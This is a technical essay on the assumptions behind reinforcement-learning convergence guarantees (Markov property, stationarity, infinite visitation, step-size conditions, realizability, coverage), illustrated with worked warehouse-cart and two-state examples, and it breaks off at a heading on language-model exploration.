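# Ergodicity, realizability and Markov assumptions behind reinforcement learning convergence guarantees

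## What a reinforcement learning guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers use it for games, robotics and control. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) notes that it has also become a standard tool for the later stages of training large language models. The theory is older than most of these uses, and its best-known results are convergence theorems, which prove that a particular algorithm, if it runs for long enough under certain conditions, ends up with the best way to act. Practical systems often break those conditions, so it is important to understand why each one is needed.

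### The model

Most of these theorems concern a Markov decision process (MDP), which models the environment with a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P$, rewards $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton doctoral thesis (Ding, 2026), describes the standard cycle. The agent observes the current state $s$ and takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ and gives a reward $R(s,a,s')$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward worth less the later it arrives.

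Suppose a warehouse cart is always either at a shelf or at a dispatch desk. At the shelf, it can scan a parcel, which gives a reward of 1 and leaves the cart where it is, or carry a parcel to the desk, which gives a reward of 0. At the desk, it can only return to the shelf, which also gives a reward of 0. Let the discount factor be $\gamma = 0.9$.

A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. Policies can also depend on the whole history, but in a finite MDP with fixed probabilities and rewards, some policy that looks only at the current state is already optimal. The usual score for a policy is its expected discounted return, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$:

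$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

A cart that scans forever earns $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. This equals $1/(1-\gamma)$, which theorists call the effective horizon because it is roughly the number of future steps that matter.

The Q-function of a policy is the same sum with the first state and action held fixed:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

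Write $Q^*$ for the Q-function of an optimal policy. An agent with the correct $Q^*$ needs no model of the environment at all, since it can act optimally by taking whichever action has the largest $Q^*$ in the current state (the "greedy" choice). $Q^*$ also satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \gamma \max_{b} Q^*(s_{t+1}, b) \,\middle|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a \right]$$

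The expectation averages over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities under $P$. The value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. The right-hand side can be computed for any table of Q-values, and the Bellman operator maps that table to the resulting one. When $\gamma$ is below 1, $Q^*$ is the only table that this operator leaves unchanged. For the cart, scanning has a value of $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, returning from the desk has a value of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and carrying a parcel has a value of $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$. The optimal policy is therefore to scan forever and never deliver anything.

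### The Q-learning theorem

Someone who knows $P$ and $R$ can compute $Q^*$ by applying the Bellman operator over and over. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, works without $P$. It keeps a lookup table with one number for each state-action pair, and after each transition it changes a single entry:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha_t\left[r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') - Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

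The step size $\alpha_t$ sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate. Suppose the cart's table starts at zero and $\alpha_t$ is 0.5. One scan raises the entry for scanning to 0.5, a second raises it to 0.975, and further scans push it up towards 10. The behaviour policy, which picks the actions during learning, can differ from the policy that the table recommends, and could choose at random throughout.

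Ding gives the convergence theorem in its usual form. Take an MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, and suppose that:

- the rewards are bounded, so that none exceeds some fixed size;
- the learner tries every state-action pair infinitely often (infinite visitation);
- for every pair, the step sizes sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum:

$$\sum_{t} \alpha_t(s,a) = \infty, \qquad \sum_{t} \alpha_t(s,a)^2 < \infty$$

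Then, with probability 1, $Q_t(s,a)$ converges to $Q^*(s,a)$ for every pair. A step size of $1/n$ on the $n$-th visit to a pair meets the last condition. "With probability 1" means that any runs on which learning fails, such as one where a fair coin lands heads forever, together have probability zero.

The list has some redundancy, because the step-size condition already implies infinite visitation. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, count a step size towards a state-action pair's sum only when the learner visits that pair. Their step sizes never exceed 1, so an infinite sum needs infinitely many visits. They date the first outline of a proof to 1989 and the first full version to 1992. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, verified the convergence of Q-learning in Lean 4, a proof assistant that checks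 every step by computer. Since the theorem is true, any dispute has to be about where it applies.

The theorem is about a table of values, so it has consequences for the agent's behaviour only if the agent uses the table to choose actions. At the shelf, the cart's two actions differ in value by 1.9, so the greedy choice is optimal whenever both entries are within 0.95 of their correct values. The theorem guarantees that the entries will eventually stay within that range, but it gives no bound on how long this takes.

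### Five conditions

Behind the theorem stand five conditions that a real system can break:

- Infinite visitation: the learner goes on trying every action in every state, without end.
- No irreversible outcomes: no mistake puts part of the environment permanently out of reach.
- Full observability: the learner sees the true state, and not just a partial or noisy sign of it.
- Stationarity: the transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time or in response to the learner's policy.
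- Realizability: the set of functions that the learner can represent includes the right answer, which for Q-learning is $Q^*$.

Of these, only infinite visitation appears in the theorem's list of assumptions. Full observability and stationarity are part of the definition of the MDP. The update rule looks up its entry by the true state, and Ding notes that an agent that cannot fully observe the state faces a different problem, a partially observable MDP. The MDP is stationary because it has one $P$ and one $R$, with no time index. Chen and colleagues state stationarity as an assumption, while many papers leave it implicit in the notation.

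The lookup table guarantees realizability because it has a separate entry for every state-action pair, so it can represent any Q-function, including $Q^*$. A neural network used in place of the table may not be able to represent $Q^*$. The deep Q-network that learned to play Atari games uses a neural network this way, and the theorem above does not cover that algorithm.

Irreversibility is the exception, because neither the theorem nor the definition of an MDP rules it out. An MDP may contain a trap, a set of states that the agent cannot leave once it has entered, and a trap can prevent infinite visitation. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) considers a learner that usually takes the action that looks best, sometimes takes a random one, and restarts only on reaching a terminal state. If this learner gets stuck in a trap of non-terminal states, it visits the pairs outside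 the trap only finitely often, so both infinite visitation and the step-size condition fail. Traps matter less when the data come from a simulator that can start in any state, since it can still supply samples of every pair, than when they come from a robot that learns in one uninterrupted run.

### Three kinds of guarantee

The theorem above guarantees convergence in the limit, as does most early theory. Chen and colleagues explain that such guarantees give little guidance on how much data an algorithm needs, because they let the number of samples go to infinity while the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon stay fixed. In modern applications, those three fixed quantities are enormous.

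A finite-sample bound does put a number on it. Such a bound typically has the form "after $N$ samples, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most $\varepsilon$", which theorists call a PAC guarantee, for "probably approximately correct". The sharpest recent example for ordinary Q-learning comes from Peng (2026), in *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning*. For a learner that follows one unbroken run under a fixed behaviour policy, with rewards between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon$ at most 1, the number of steps that suffices is

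$$\widetilde{O}\left(\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2} + h\right)$$

Here $\mu_{\min}$ is the long-run share of steps that the behaviour policy spends on the pair it tries least, and $h$ is the largest expected travel time between two pairs when the process runs in reverse. The $\widetilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms. Peng assumes irreducibility, meaning that the behaviour policy can eventually get from any pair to any other. This assumption replaces the limit theorem's condition of infinite visitation. Chen and colleagues give an earlier bound under a stronger assumption, uniform ergodicity, which also requires the influence of the starting point to decay at a geometric rate.

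Suppose an MDP has 100 states and 10 actions, and the behaviour policy tries all 1,000 pairs equally often. For an error of at most 1, the first term is ten million steps when $\gamma = 0.9$ and a hundred billion when $\gamma = 0.99$, leaving out constants and logarithms. These are worst-case figures, and many problems are far easier. But Chen and colleagues present an MDP with four states and two actions on which plain Q-learning with standard step sizes needs the fourth power, so a tighter proof could not remove it for that algorithm.

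A finite-sample bound also differs from the limit theorem in what it guarantees, not only in giving a time. Peng uses a constant step size, chosen to suit the target $\varepsilon$. The squares of a constant step size do not have a finite sum, so the limit theorem does not apply. The table gets within $\varepsilon$ of $Q^*$, but if the environment is random, it will generally keep fluctuating afterwards.

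Neither of these guarantees concerns the reward that the learner earns while it is learning. Consider a cart that chooses at random at the shelf forever. It meets every condition of the convergence theorem (given suitable step sizes), and its table converges to $Q^*$. Yet it collects on average a third of a unit of reward per step, against 1 for the optimal policy, and it never improves. A regret bound addresses exactly this loss. When learning proceeds in $K$ episodes that start in states $s_1^k$, and the learner follows policy $\pi^k$ in episode $k$, the regret is

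$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^*(s_1^k) - V^{\pi^k}(s_1^k)\right)$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under $\pi$, and $V^*$ is the best possible. If regret grows more slowly than $K$, the average loss per episode shrinks to zero. Chen and colleagues show that a regret bound of this kind also yields a PAC guarantee: pick one of the $K$ policies at random, and it is probably close to optimal.

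Low regret does not rule out severe mistakes. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) observe in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that regret adds up all losses, so it does not distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones. An algorithm with the best possible regret may still make infinitely many mistakes of any size. In their medical example, infinitely many patients could get the worst possible treatment. An ordinary PAC bound limits mistakes at only one accuracy level, and many PAC algorithms stop learning once they reach it.

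Their remedy, uniform-PAC, limits the number of mistakes at every accuracy level at once. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, relies on the fact that any such guarantee implies a regret bound. But uniform-PAC limits only how many bad episodes occur, not when they occur. According to *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a uniform-PAC algorithm can still play a significantly bad policy very late, which is a serious limitation when a single action could be catastrophic.

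### Three failures

When a trained system does something its designer did not want, the cause may lie in one of three places.

The first possibility is that learning does not converge. If random scanner errors make the cart's reward for a scan vary, and the step size stays at 0.5, the Q-values keep changing however long training lasts.

The second is a suboptimal limit, where learning settles on a policy that is not optimal for the training reward. Suppose the designer changes the rewards to 1 for carrying a parcel to the desk and 0.1 for a scan. A cart that never tries carrying ends up with a value of 1 for scanning and keeps its initial value of 0 for carrying. Its greedy policy is therefore to scan, even though delivering and returning forever would have been worth about 5.3.

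The third is reward mismatch, where the policy is optimal for the training reward but is not what the designer wanted. The original cart is an example if the designer rewarded scans expecting them to accompany deliveries. The table converged to the correct $Q^*$, and the greedy policy for $Q^*$ scans the same parcel forever.

When its conditions hold, the convergence theorem excludes non-convergence and suboptimal limits. It cannot exclude reward mismatch, because the reward function is one of its inputs. Ding describes the reward as the place where the desired outcome gets a numerical form, and the theorem takes over only after someone has done that. The same proof works for every bounded reward function, including one with a misplaced minus sign, and $Q^*$ simply changes to match. (Whether convergence also shows that a trained agent seeks reward is a further inference.)

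Better learning can therefore make a mismatch worse. Under the original rewards, the cart arrives at the desk with a parcel on about one step in three when it acts at random, but never when it acts on its converged table.

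## Where each assumption enters the proof for Q-learning

*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proved the convergence of Q-learning using a construction that works only for that algorithm. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993) and *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) later connected Q-learning to stochastic approximation, the theory of solving an equation from noisy measurements. Here the equation is the Bellman equation, and each observed transition is one noisy measurement of its right-hand side. The role of each condition is easier to see in the stochastic approximation proofs.

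### A two-state example

In state A, "stay" gives a reward of 1, and "go" gives 0 and leads to state B. In B, "stay" gives a reward of 2, and "return" gives 0 and leads back to A. The discount factor is 0.9. Staying in B forever has value $2/(1-0.9) = 20$, so going there from A has value $0.9 \times 20 = 18$. Staying in A for one more step first has value $1 + 0.9 \times 18 = 17.2$, and returning from B has value $0.9 \times 18 = 16.2$. The best policy is to go to B and stay there, but the values of the two actions in A differ by only 0.8.

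Starting from zero, three sweeps of the Bellman operator over all four entries give:

| Sweep | A, stay | A, go | B, stay | B, return | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 3.42 | 5.42 | 1.71 | 14.58 |
| $Q^*$ | 17.2 | 18 | 20 | 16.2 | 0 |

Each sweep multiplies the largest error by 0.9. The greedy policy is already optimal after the third sweep, although every entry is still wrong by more than 14. The size of the largest error alone doesn't guarantee an optimal policy until that error falls below 0.4, half the gap in A, which takes 38 sweeps.

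### Why the largest error shrinks

The factor of 0.9 is no accident of this example. Write $\mathcal{B}$ for the Bellman operator and take any two tables $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. The expected rewards cancel, which leaves

$$\left|(\mathcal{B}Q_1)(s,a) - (\mathcal{B}Q_2)(s,a)\right| = \gamma\left|\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\left[\max_b Q_1(s',b) - \max_b Q_2(s',b)\right]\right| \le \gamma \max_{s',b}\left|Q_1(s',b)-Q_2(s',b)\right|$$

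The inequality holds because the best values at a next state cannot differ by more than the largest difference between the tables, and averaging over next states cannot increase that difference. An operator that satisfies such an inequality is called a contraction. If $Q_2$ is $Q^*$, which the operator leaves unchanged, then applying the operator multiplies the largest error of $Q_1$ by at most $\gamma$.

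The proof first uses stationarity here. The rewards cancel because both tables are updated with the same $R$, and the averages over next states have the same weights because both updates use the same $P$. If $R$ or $P$ changed between sweeps, each sweep would move the table towards a different $Q^*$.

The argument also requires $\gamma$ to be below 1, but Watkins and Dayan extend their theorem to undiscounted problems in which every policy eventually reaches a final state. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* derives a replacement for the discount factor when the agent maximises its probability of reaching a target. Let $T_s$ be the longest expected time to termination from state $s$ under any policy. When each error is divided by $T_s$, the largest result shrinks by a factor of $1 - 1/\max_s T_s$. If the longest expected time from any state is 10 steps, the effect is the same as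 that of a discount factor of 0.9.

### Splitting an update into two parts

Q-learning cannot apply $\mathcal{B}$ exactly, since each update uses only one sampled reward $r_t$ and next state $s'$. Let $\Delta_t = Q_t - Q^*$ be the error of the table. Subtracting $Q^*(s,a)$ from both sides of the update rule gives, for the pair just visited,

$$\Delta_{t+1}(s,a) = (1-\alpha_t)\,\Delta_t(s,a) + \alpha_t\left[F_t + w_t\right]$$

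where

$$F_t = \gamma\left[\max_b Q_t(s',b) - \max_b Q^*(s',b)\right], \qquad w_t = r_t + \gamma\max_b Q^*(s',b) - Q^*(s,a)$$

The course notes *Q-Learning* (2025) use this split. The first term, $F_t$, comes from the table's existing error at the next state, and its size is at most $\gamma$ times the largest current error. The second term, $w_t$, is noise, the amount by which the sampled reward and next state differ from what $Q^*$ predicts on average. Since the update is linear, one can track the effects of the two terms separately and then add them.

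In the two-state example nothing is random, so $w_t$ is always zero. Here are six updates from a table of zeros, with a step size of $1/n$ on the $n$-th visit to a pair:

| Step | Pair | Step size | Target | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, stay | 1 | $1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$ | 1 |
| 2 | A, go | 1 | $0 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0$ | 0 |
| 3 | B, stay | 1 | $2 + 0.9 \times 0 = 2$ | 2 |
| 4 | B, stay | 1/2 | $2 + 0.9 \times 2 = 3.8$ | 2.9 |
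| 5 | B, return | 1 | $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ | 0.9 |
| 6 | A, go | 1/2 | $0 + 0.9 \times 2.9 = 2.61$ | 1.305 |

Step 2 changes nothing, because both entries for B are still zero. By step 6 the entry for "go" includes some of the reward in B and is now larger than the entry for "stay". The largest error has fallen from 20 to 17.1.

### Why the noise averages to zero

The proof needs $w_t$ to have an expected value of zero given everything that has happened so far. Regehr and Ayoub put the requirement on the environment into one equation:

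$$\Pr(s_{t+1} = s' \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t) = P(s' \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The right side does not depend on the earlier history, which is the Markov property, and $P$ has no time index, which is stationarity. If the rewards also satisfy both conditions, the average of $r_t + \gamma \max_b Q^*(s',b)$ is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, so it equals $Q^*(s,a)$ and the noise averages to zero.

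To see what happens without the Markov property, suppose that "stay" in A pays 2 if the previous action was also "stay" in A, and 0 otherwise. A behaviour policy that stays in A half the time will see an average reward of 1 for staying, and one that stays nine times in ten will see 1.8. There is no longer a single correct number for the table to estimate. (Q-learning can still converge on such data, but to values that depend on how the agent behaved, as the section on incomplete observations explains.)

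The equation does not restrict how the learner picks its actions. Tsitsiklis allows the choice to depend on the entire past, as long as it does not use advance knowledge of the noise. The learner may therefore explore using the Q-table it is still updating, provided that it visits every state-action pair often enough.

It also matters that the algorithm stores action values, not just state values. Jaakkola and colleagues point out that the maximum in the equation for $Q^*$ is inside the expectation, so one sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate of the whole right-hand side. In the equation for state values, the maximum is outside, taken over several expectations that the learner does not know, and using the largest of several noisy estimates would tend to overstate the value.

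Bounded rewards keep the noise $w_t$ bounded, because if no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in absolute value, no entry of $Q^*$ exceeds $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value. This condition is stronger than necessary, since Tsitsiklis assumes only that the rewards have finite variance.

### What the step sizes do

Noise with zero mean can still keep the values in the table changing. The theorem's two step-size conditions ensure that the step sizes remove this noise without stopping the learning too early. They are known as the Robbins–Monro conditions, after a 1951 paper by Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro.

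The condition that the squared step sizes have a finite sum makes the noise average out. Suppose "stay" in A gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, so that its average is still 1 and $Q^*$ does not change. Each $w_t$ for that pair is then $+1$ or $-1$. With a step size of $1/n$, the noise part of the entry is the average of these terms, and its standard deviation is 0.01 after 10,000 visits. With a constant step size of 0.5, the standard deviation settles near 0.58. Even when the other entries are exactly right, the entry for "stay" then rises above 18 at least a tenth of the time, which makes the greedy policy choose the wrong action in A.

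The condition that the step sizes themselves sum to infinity deals with the initial error. Suppose that from some time on, no entry is wrong by more than $D$. Every target is then within $\gamma D$ of the correct value, apart from the fading noise. After more visits, an entry is a weighted average of its old value and these better targets, and the weight on the old value is

$$\prod_i (1-\alpha_i) \le e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i}$$

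If the step sizes sum to infinity, this weight goes to zero, and the entry's error eventually falls below a number slightly above $\gamma D$, say $0.91D$ in the example. Because the number of pairs is finite, there is a time by which this has happened for every pair. The argument then repeats with $0.91D$ as the new bound. The successive bounds go to zero, so the table converges to $Q^*$.

The proof uses infinite visitation here because only visits to a state-action pair add to its sum of step sizes. If the learner stops visiting a pair, some of the old value stays in its entry forever, and the bound on the error across the whole table can stop shrinking. In the example, a greedy learner that starts from zero and happens to try "stay" in A first settles on a suboptimal policy that collects 10, while the optimal policy would collect 18.

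If the step size depends on the total number of steps and not on the visits to each pair, visiting every pair infinitely often does not guarantee convergence. Suppose the step size is $1/t$ at step $t$, and the learner visits one pair only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The step sizes for that pair are then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1. About 29% of the pair's initial error would remain even if every target were correct.

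Meeting both conditions does not ensure fast convergence. Suppose a learner starts from zero and only repeats "stay" in B. With a step size of $1/n$, each visit multiplies the error by $1 - 0.1/n$. Halving the initial error of 20 takes about 530 visits, and reducing it to 0.4 takes about $5 \times 10^{16}$. With a step size of $n^{-0.7}$, which also meets both conditions, the error falls to 0.4 in about 4,600 visits.

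*Q-Learning for Reachability* reports a similar problem in an experiment. On a benchmark where the target is at least 76 steps from the start, an undiscounted learner with step sizes of $1/n$ provably converges, but its error was still 1.0, the largest possible, after 280 million samples, even though every episode reached the target. A version that applied each episode's updates in reverse order, which also provably converges, reached zero error within 215 samples.

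### What the lookup table contributes

The lookup table can represent $Q^*$, and each update changes only one entry, so an update that improves the estimate for one state-action pair cannot worsen the estimate for another.

Suppose the learner stores one value for staying and one for leaving, and uses them in both states. The correct values for "stay" are 17.2 in A and 20 in B, so a single value must be wrong by at least 1.4 in one of them. A larger problem is that the learner must prefer the same kind of action in both states, while the optimal policy leaves A and stays in B. Each update for A also changes the value in B, so the argument about falling ceilings no longer holds. Watkins and Dayan warned that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a lookup table, and a later section shows that it can diverge with some function approximators.

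### Why traps matter only in some settings

The proof so far does not require the agent to be able to undo its actions. Watkins and Dayan note that an update can even begin in a state unrelated to the one where the previous update ended.

In a single run without resets, however, the agent must get back to a state before it can try an action there again. Suppose that "return" instead gives a reward of 0 and leaves the agent in B. The correct values in A are unchanged. If the run begins like the one above, with "stay" and then "go", the agent enters B at step 2 and never comes back, so the entries for A stay at 1 and 0 while those for B converge.

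The error in A does not hurt the agent during this run, because the agent will never need those entries again. But if an engineer copies the table into a second agent that starts in A, that agent's greedy policy will stay there and collect 10 when it could have collected 18. A trap can therefore leave an error that has no visible effect in training and matters only when someone uses the table elsewhere.

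### The same theorem as a card game

Watkins and Dayan proved the theorem differently, separating the algorithm from its environment more cleanly. They imagine the learner writing each transition on a card, with its reward and next state, and piling the cards up in order. These cards define a game. To take an action in some state, the player searches down from the top for a card with that state and action, then flips a coin whose chance of heads is the step size used for that transition. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state, and continues with only the cards below it. On tails, the player looks for an older card with the same state and action. If none is left, the game ends and the player receives the initial table entry for that pair as a final reward.

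The optimal value of each action in this game equals its current entry in the Q-table. For instance, after the six updates above, a player who chooses "go" in A is equally likely to use the card from step 6, worth $0.9 \times 2.9 = 2.61$, or the card from step 2, worth 0. The average is 1.305, as in the table.

Regehr and Ayoub prove this equality for every possible sequence of transitions, as long as the step sizes lie between 0 and 1. The environment need not be Markov or stationary, and the learner need not visit every pair. Those conditions matter only in the second half of the proof, which shows that the game's rewards and transition probabilities converge to the real ones. When the conditions fail, a Q-learner with a lookup table still solves a decision problem exactly, but that problem comes from the learner's own record of the past and may differ from the environment in which the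 designer wanted it to do well.

### Machine-checked proofs

Putting the theorem into a proof assistant forces its author to state every hypothesis. Earlier projects had formalised methods for known MDPs, and two of them, in the proof assistants Coq and Isabelle, had formalised a general theorem by Aryeh Dvoretzky from which some versions of Q-learning follow. According to Zhang, none had completed the proof for Q-learning itself. Zhang's version in Lean covers a learner that follows one continuous run in a finite MDP with a discount factor below 1, and it assumes that:

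- the behaviour policy stays fixed;
- the sequence of state-action pairs is irreducible, as in Peng's finite-sample bound, and aperiodic (returns to a pair do not follow a fixed rhythm, such as every second step);
- the step size at step $t$ is $1/(t+2)^{\nu}$, with $\nu$ strictly between 2/3 and 1.

Irreducibility again replaces the assumption of infinite visitation, and it rules out traps from which some pairs can't be reached. Zhang's step sizes depend on the total number of steps, as in most practical code, so the proof also has to exclude cases like the pair visited only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Irreducibility excludes them by ensuring that each pair gets a positive share of the steps in the long run.

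Some of the other hypotheses come from the method of proof and could be weaker. Successive transitions in a run depend on each other, so Zhang groups the steps into blocks, within which the influence of the starting point fades. The proof uses aperiodicity here, and the blocks also lead to the limit of 2/3. A proof on paper already covers $\nu = 1$. When the samples are independent, Zhang's formal theorem allows any step sizes that meet the Robbins–Monro conditions.

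The proof also has to get around the fact that the largest error is awkward to handle with calculus. Zhang uses a smooth substitute, the $p$-norm, which adds up the $p$-th powers of the errors and takes the $p$-th root. The larger $p$ is, the closer this comes to the largest error. If the rarest of $N$ pairs takes up a share $\mu_{\min}$ of the steps, it is enough that

$$\left[1-\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)\right]N^{1/p} < 1$$

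When actions are chosen at random in the two-state example, each state-action pair gets a quarter of the steps, and $p$ must be at least 55. If any pair's share were zero, no value of $p$ would work.

For a Markov chain, the expected update given the history can be computed from the transition probabilities and the current state. Proving this equation took roughly 1,000 lines of Lean, about a tenth of the project, though humans find it obvious and a paper proof may give it one line.

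The formal theorem does not yet cover a behaviour policy that changes as the Q-table changes, although most Q-learners explore this way. The pen-and-paper proofs by Tsitsiklis and by Regehr and Ayoub cover such learners if they keep visiting every state-action pair. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement has its intended meaning, so Zhang leaves that to human experts.

### Conditions and consequences

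| Condition | Step of the proof | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Markov property, with the state fully observed | The noise has mean zero given the history | The average target can depend on past behaviour, so any limit may differ from $Q^*$ |
| Stationarity | One $P$ and one $R$ define a fixed $Q^*$ | The target moves, and shrinking steps make the table slow to follow |
| Infinite visitation | Each pair's step sizes can sum to infinity | Old errors remain, and the limit may be suboptimal |
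| Finite sum of squared step sizes | The noise part goes to zero | In a random environment, the entries keep fluctuating |
| Discount factor below 1 | The Bellman operator shrinks the largest error | The argument fails unless something else, such as certain termination, replaces it |
| Lookup table | The learner can store $Q^*$ and change one entry at a time | $Q^*$ may be out of reach, and one update can spoil other values |
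| No traps, in a single run without resets | The agent can keep returning to every pair | Entries outside the trap stop changing |

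## Visiting every state and action

In the two-state example, a greedy learner that tries "stay" first in A ends up with 10 when it could earn 18. The first "stay" raises the entry for that action above zero while the entry for "go" remains at zero, so the learner keeps choosing "stay" however long training lasts.

If every entry starts at 30, which is more than any policy can earn, one "stay" with a step size of 0.5 lowers its entry to 29, and the greedy learner tries "go" next. This trick, called optimistic initialisation, makes untried actions look better than tried ones. But the effect wears off after finitely many tries, and the convergence theorem requires infinitely many.

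### Ways to keep exploring

The simplest remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, where the learner picks a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and the greedy action otherwise. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, a learner in A that currently prefers "stay" still picks "go" about once in 20 steps. The learner then visits every state and action infinitely often, provided it can always get back to every state. Restarts can also ensure infinite visits. In *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, every episode is certain to end, the next one begins at a fixed initial state, and every other state is reachable from there.

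With a fixed $\epsilon$, even a learner with a perfect table would keep leaving B on one step in 20. Engineers therefore usually reduce $\epsilon$ over time, but they can reduce it too quickly. If the learner explores with probability $1/n$ on its $n$-th visit to a state, these probabilities sum to infinity, and with infinitely many visits it tries every action infinitely often. If it explores with probability $1/n^2$, the sum is about 1.6, and exploration eventually stops. Random actions can also cause harm that cannot be undone, as the next section explains.

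Another remedy is to start each episode from a random state and action, which textbooks call exploring starts. This guarantees that every state-action pair is visited infinitely often, but not every algorithm then converges. *On the Convergence of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm* (Wang and Ross, 2020) studies a learner that estimates each Q-value by averaging the total returns of past episodes. Those averages include returns from earlier, worse policies, and a general proof of convergence had been missing for more than 20 years. In 2002, Tsitsiklis proved convergence for discounted returns when every pair starts the same number of episodes. Wang and Ross removed both requirements, but only for environments where an optimal policy never revisits a state within an episode. These include blackjack and every deterministic task that an optimal policy finishes.

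Neither remedy works well in large problems. Exploring starts need a simulator that can begin in any state, and 100 yes-or-no features already give about $10^{30}$ possible states. Epsilon-greedy exploration can fail even in a tiny environment. Suppose the learner must pass through ten states in a row to reach the only large reward, and the greedy action in each is to turn back. With two actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the learner gets through with probability $0.05^{10}$, or about once in ten trillion episodes.

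Better exploration methods give extra credit to actions that the learner has rarely tried, so that it returns to the parts of the environment it knows least. For a table with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* gives the best possible rate as about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. With ten states, two actions, ten steps and an error of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is two million episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. An agent can also explore before anyone has specified a reward and collect data that works for any reward, but the number of episodes then grows by another factor of $S$. All these figures increase with the number of states, so they do not help when there are $10^{30}$ states.

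### What poor coverage costs

With finite data, the relevant question is how well the data cover what a good policy does. The standard measure is the concentrability coefficient. Let $d^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that an optimal policy spends on a pair, and $\mu(s,a)$ the pair's share of the data. Then

$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

In the two-state example, an optimal policy that starts in A takes "go" once, which accounts for 0.1 of its discounted visits, and then always takes "stay" in B, which accounts for the other 0.9. If the data contain all four state-action pairs equally often, $C$ is $0.9/0.25 = 3.6$. If "stay" in B makes up only 1% of the data, $C$ rises to at least 90.

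*PAC Guarantees* observes that nearly every bound on the number of samples is a product of the same few factors:

$$N \approx \text{coverage} \times \text{complexity} \times \text{poly}(H) \times \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} \times \log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

"Complexity" stands for the size of the problem, such as $SA$ for a table. When a learner must use a fixed dataset, the coverage factor grows with $C$. If the factor equals $C$, the second dataset must be 25 times as large as the first. If the dataset never includes "stay" in B, $C$ is infinite, and no amount of data is enough without further assumptions.

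This condition is weaker than infinite visitation, because the data need not include actions that a good policy avoids, such as "return" from B. But if the initial entry for "return" is too high, the learner would wrongly favor that action, and no data would correct the entry. Methods for fixed datasets therefore lower the estimated values of poorly covered actions, whereas an exploring learner raises them.

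### Policy gradients and the starting distribution

Policy-gradient methods, the usual choice for language models, adjust the policy's probabilities directly, in the direction that raises the expected return. The effect of a small change in one state is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, d^{\pi}(s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $d^\pi(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the current policy spends in $s$. If the policy never reaches a state, the gradient there is zero, however bad the policy's choice would be.

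Suppose every episode of the two-state example starts in A, and the current policy stays in A but would return from B. Under this policy, staying in B for one step is worth $2 + 0.9 \times 9 = 10.1$, against 9 for returning, but the policy never visits B, so its wrong choice there is never corrected. As long as the policy would return immediately from B, going there from A is worth only 8.1, against 10 for staying in A. No small change to the policy helps, and it keeps earning 10 when it could earn 18. If half the episodes start in B, the learner learns to stay there, and after that the gradient in A favours "go".

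Agarwal, Kakade, Lee and Mahajan turned this into a general condition in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2021). Their bound on the remaining loss contains the factor $\max_s d^{\pi^*}(s)/\mu(s)$, where $\mu$ is now the distribution of starting states. This factor is infinite when all episodes start in A and 1.8 when half of them start in B. If the factor is finite, a policy that no small change can improve is optimal, but if it is infinite, such a policy may be suboptimal.

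### How a language model explores

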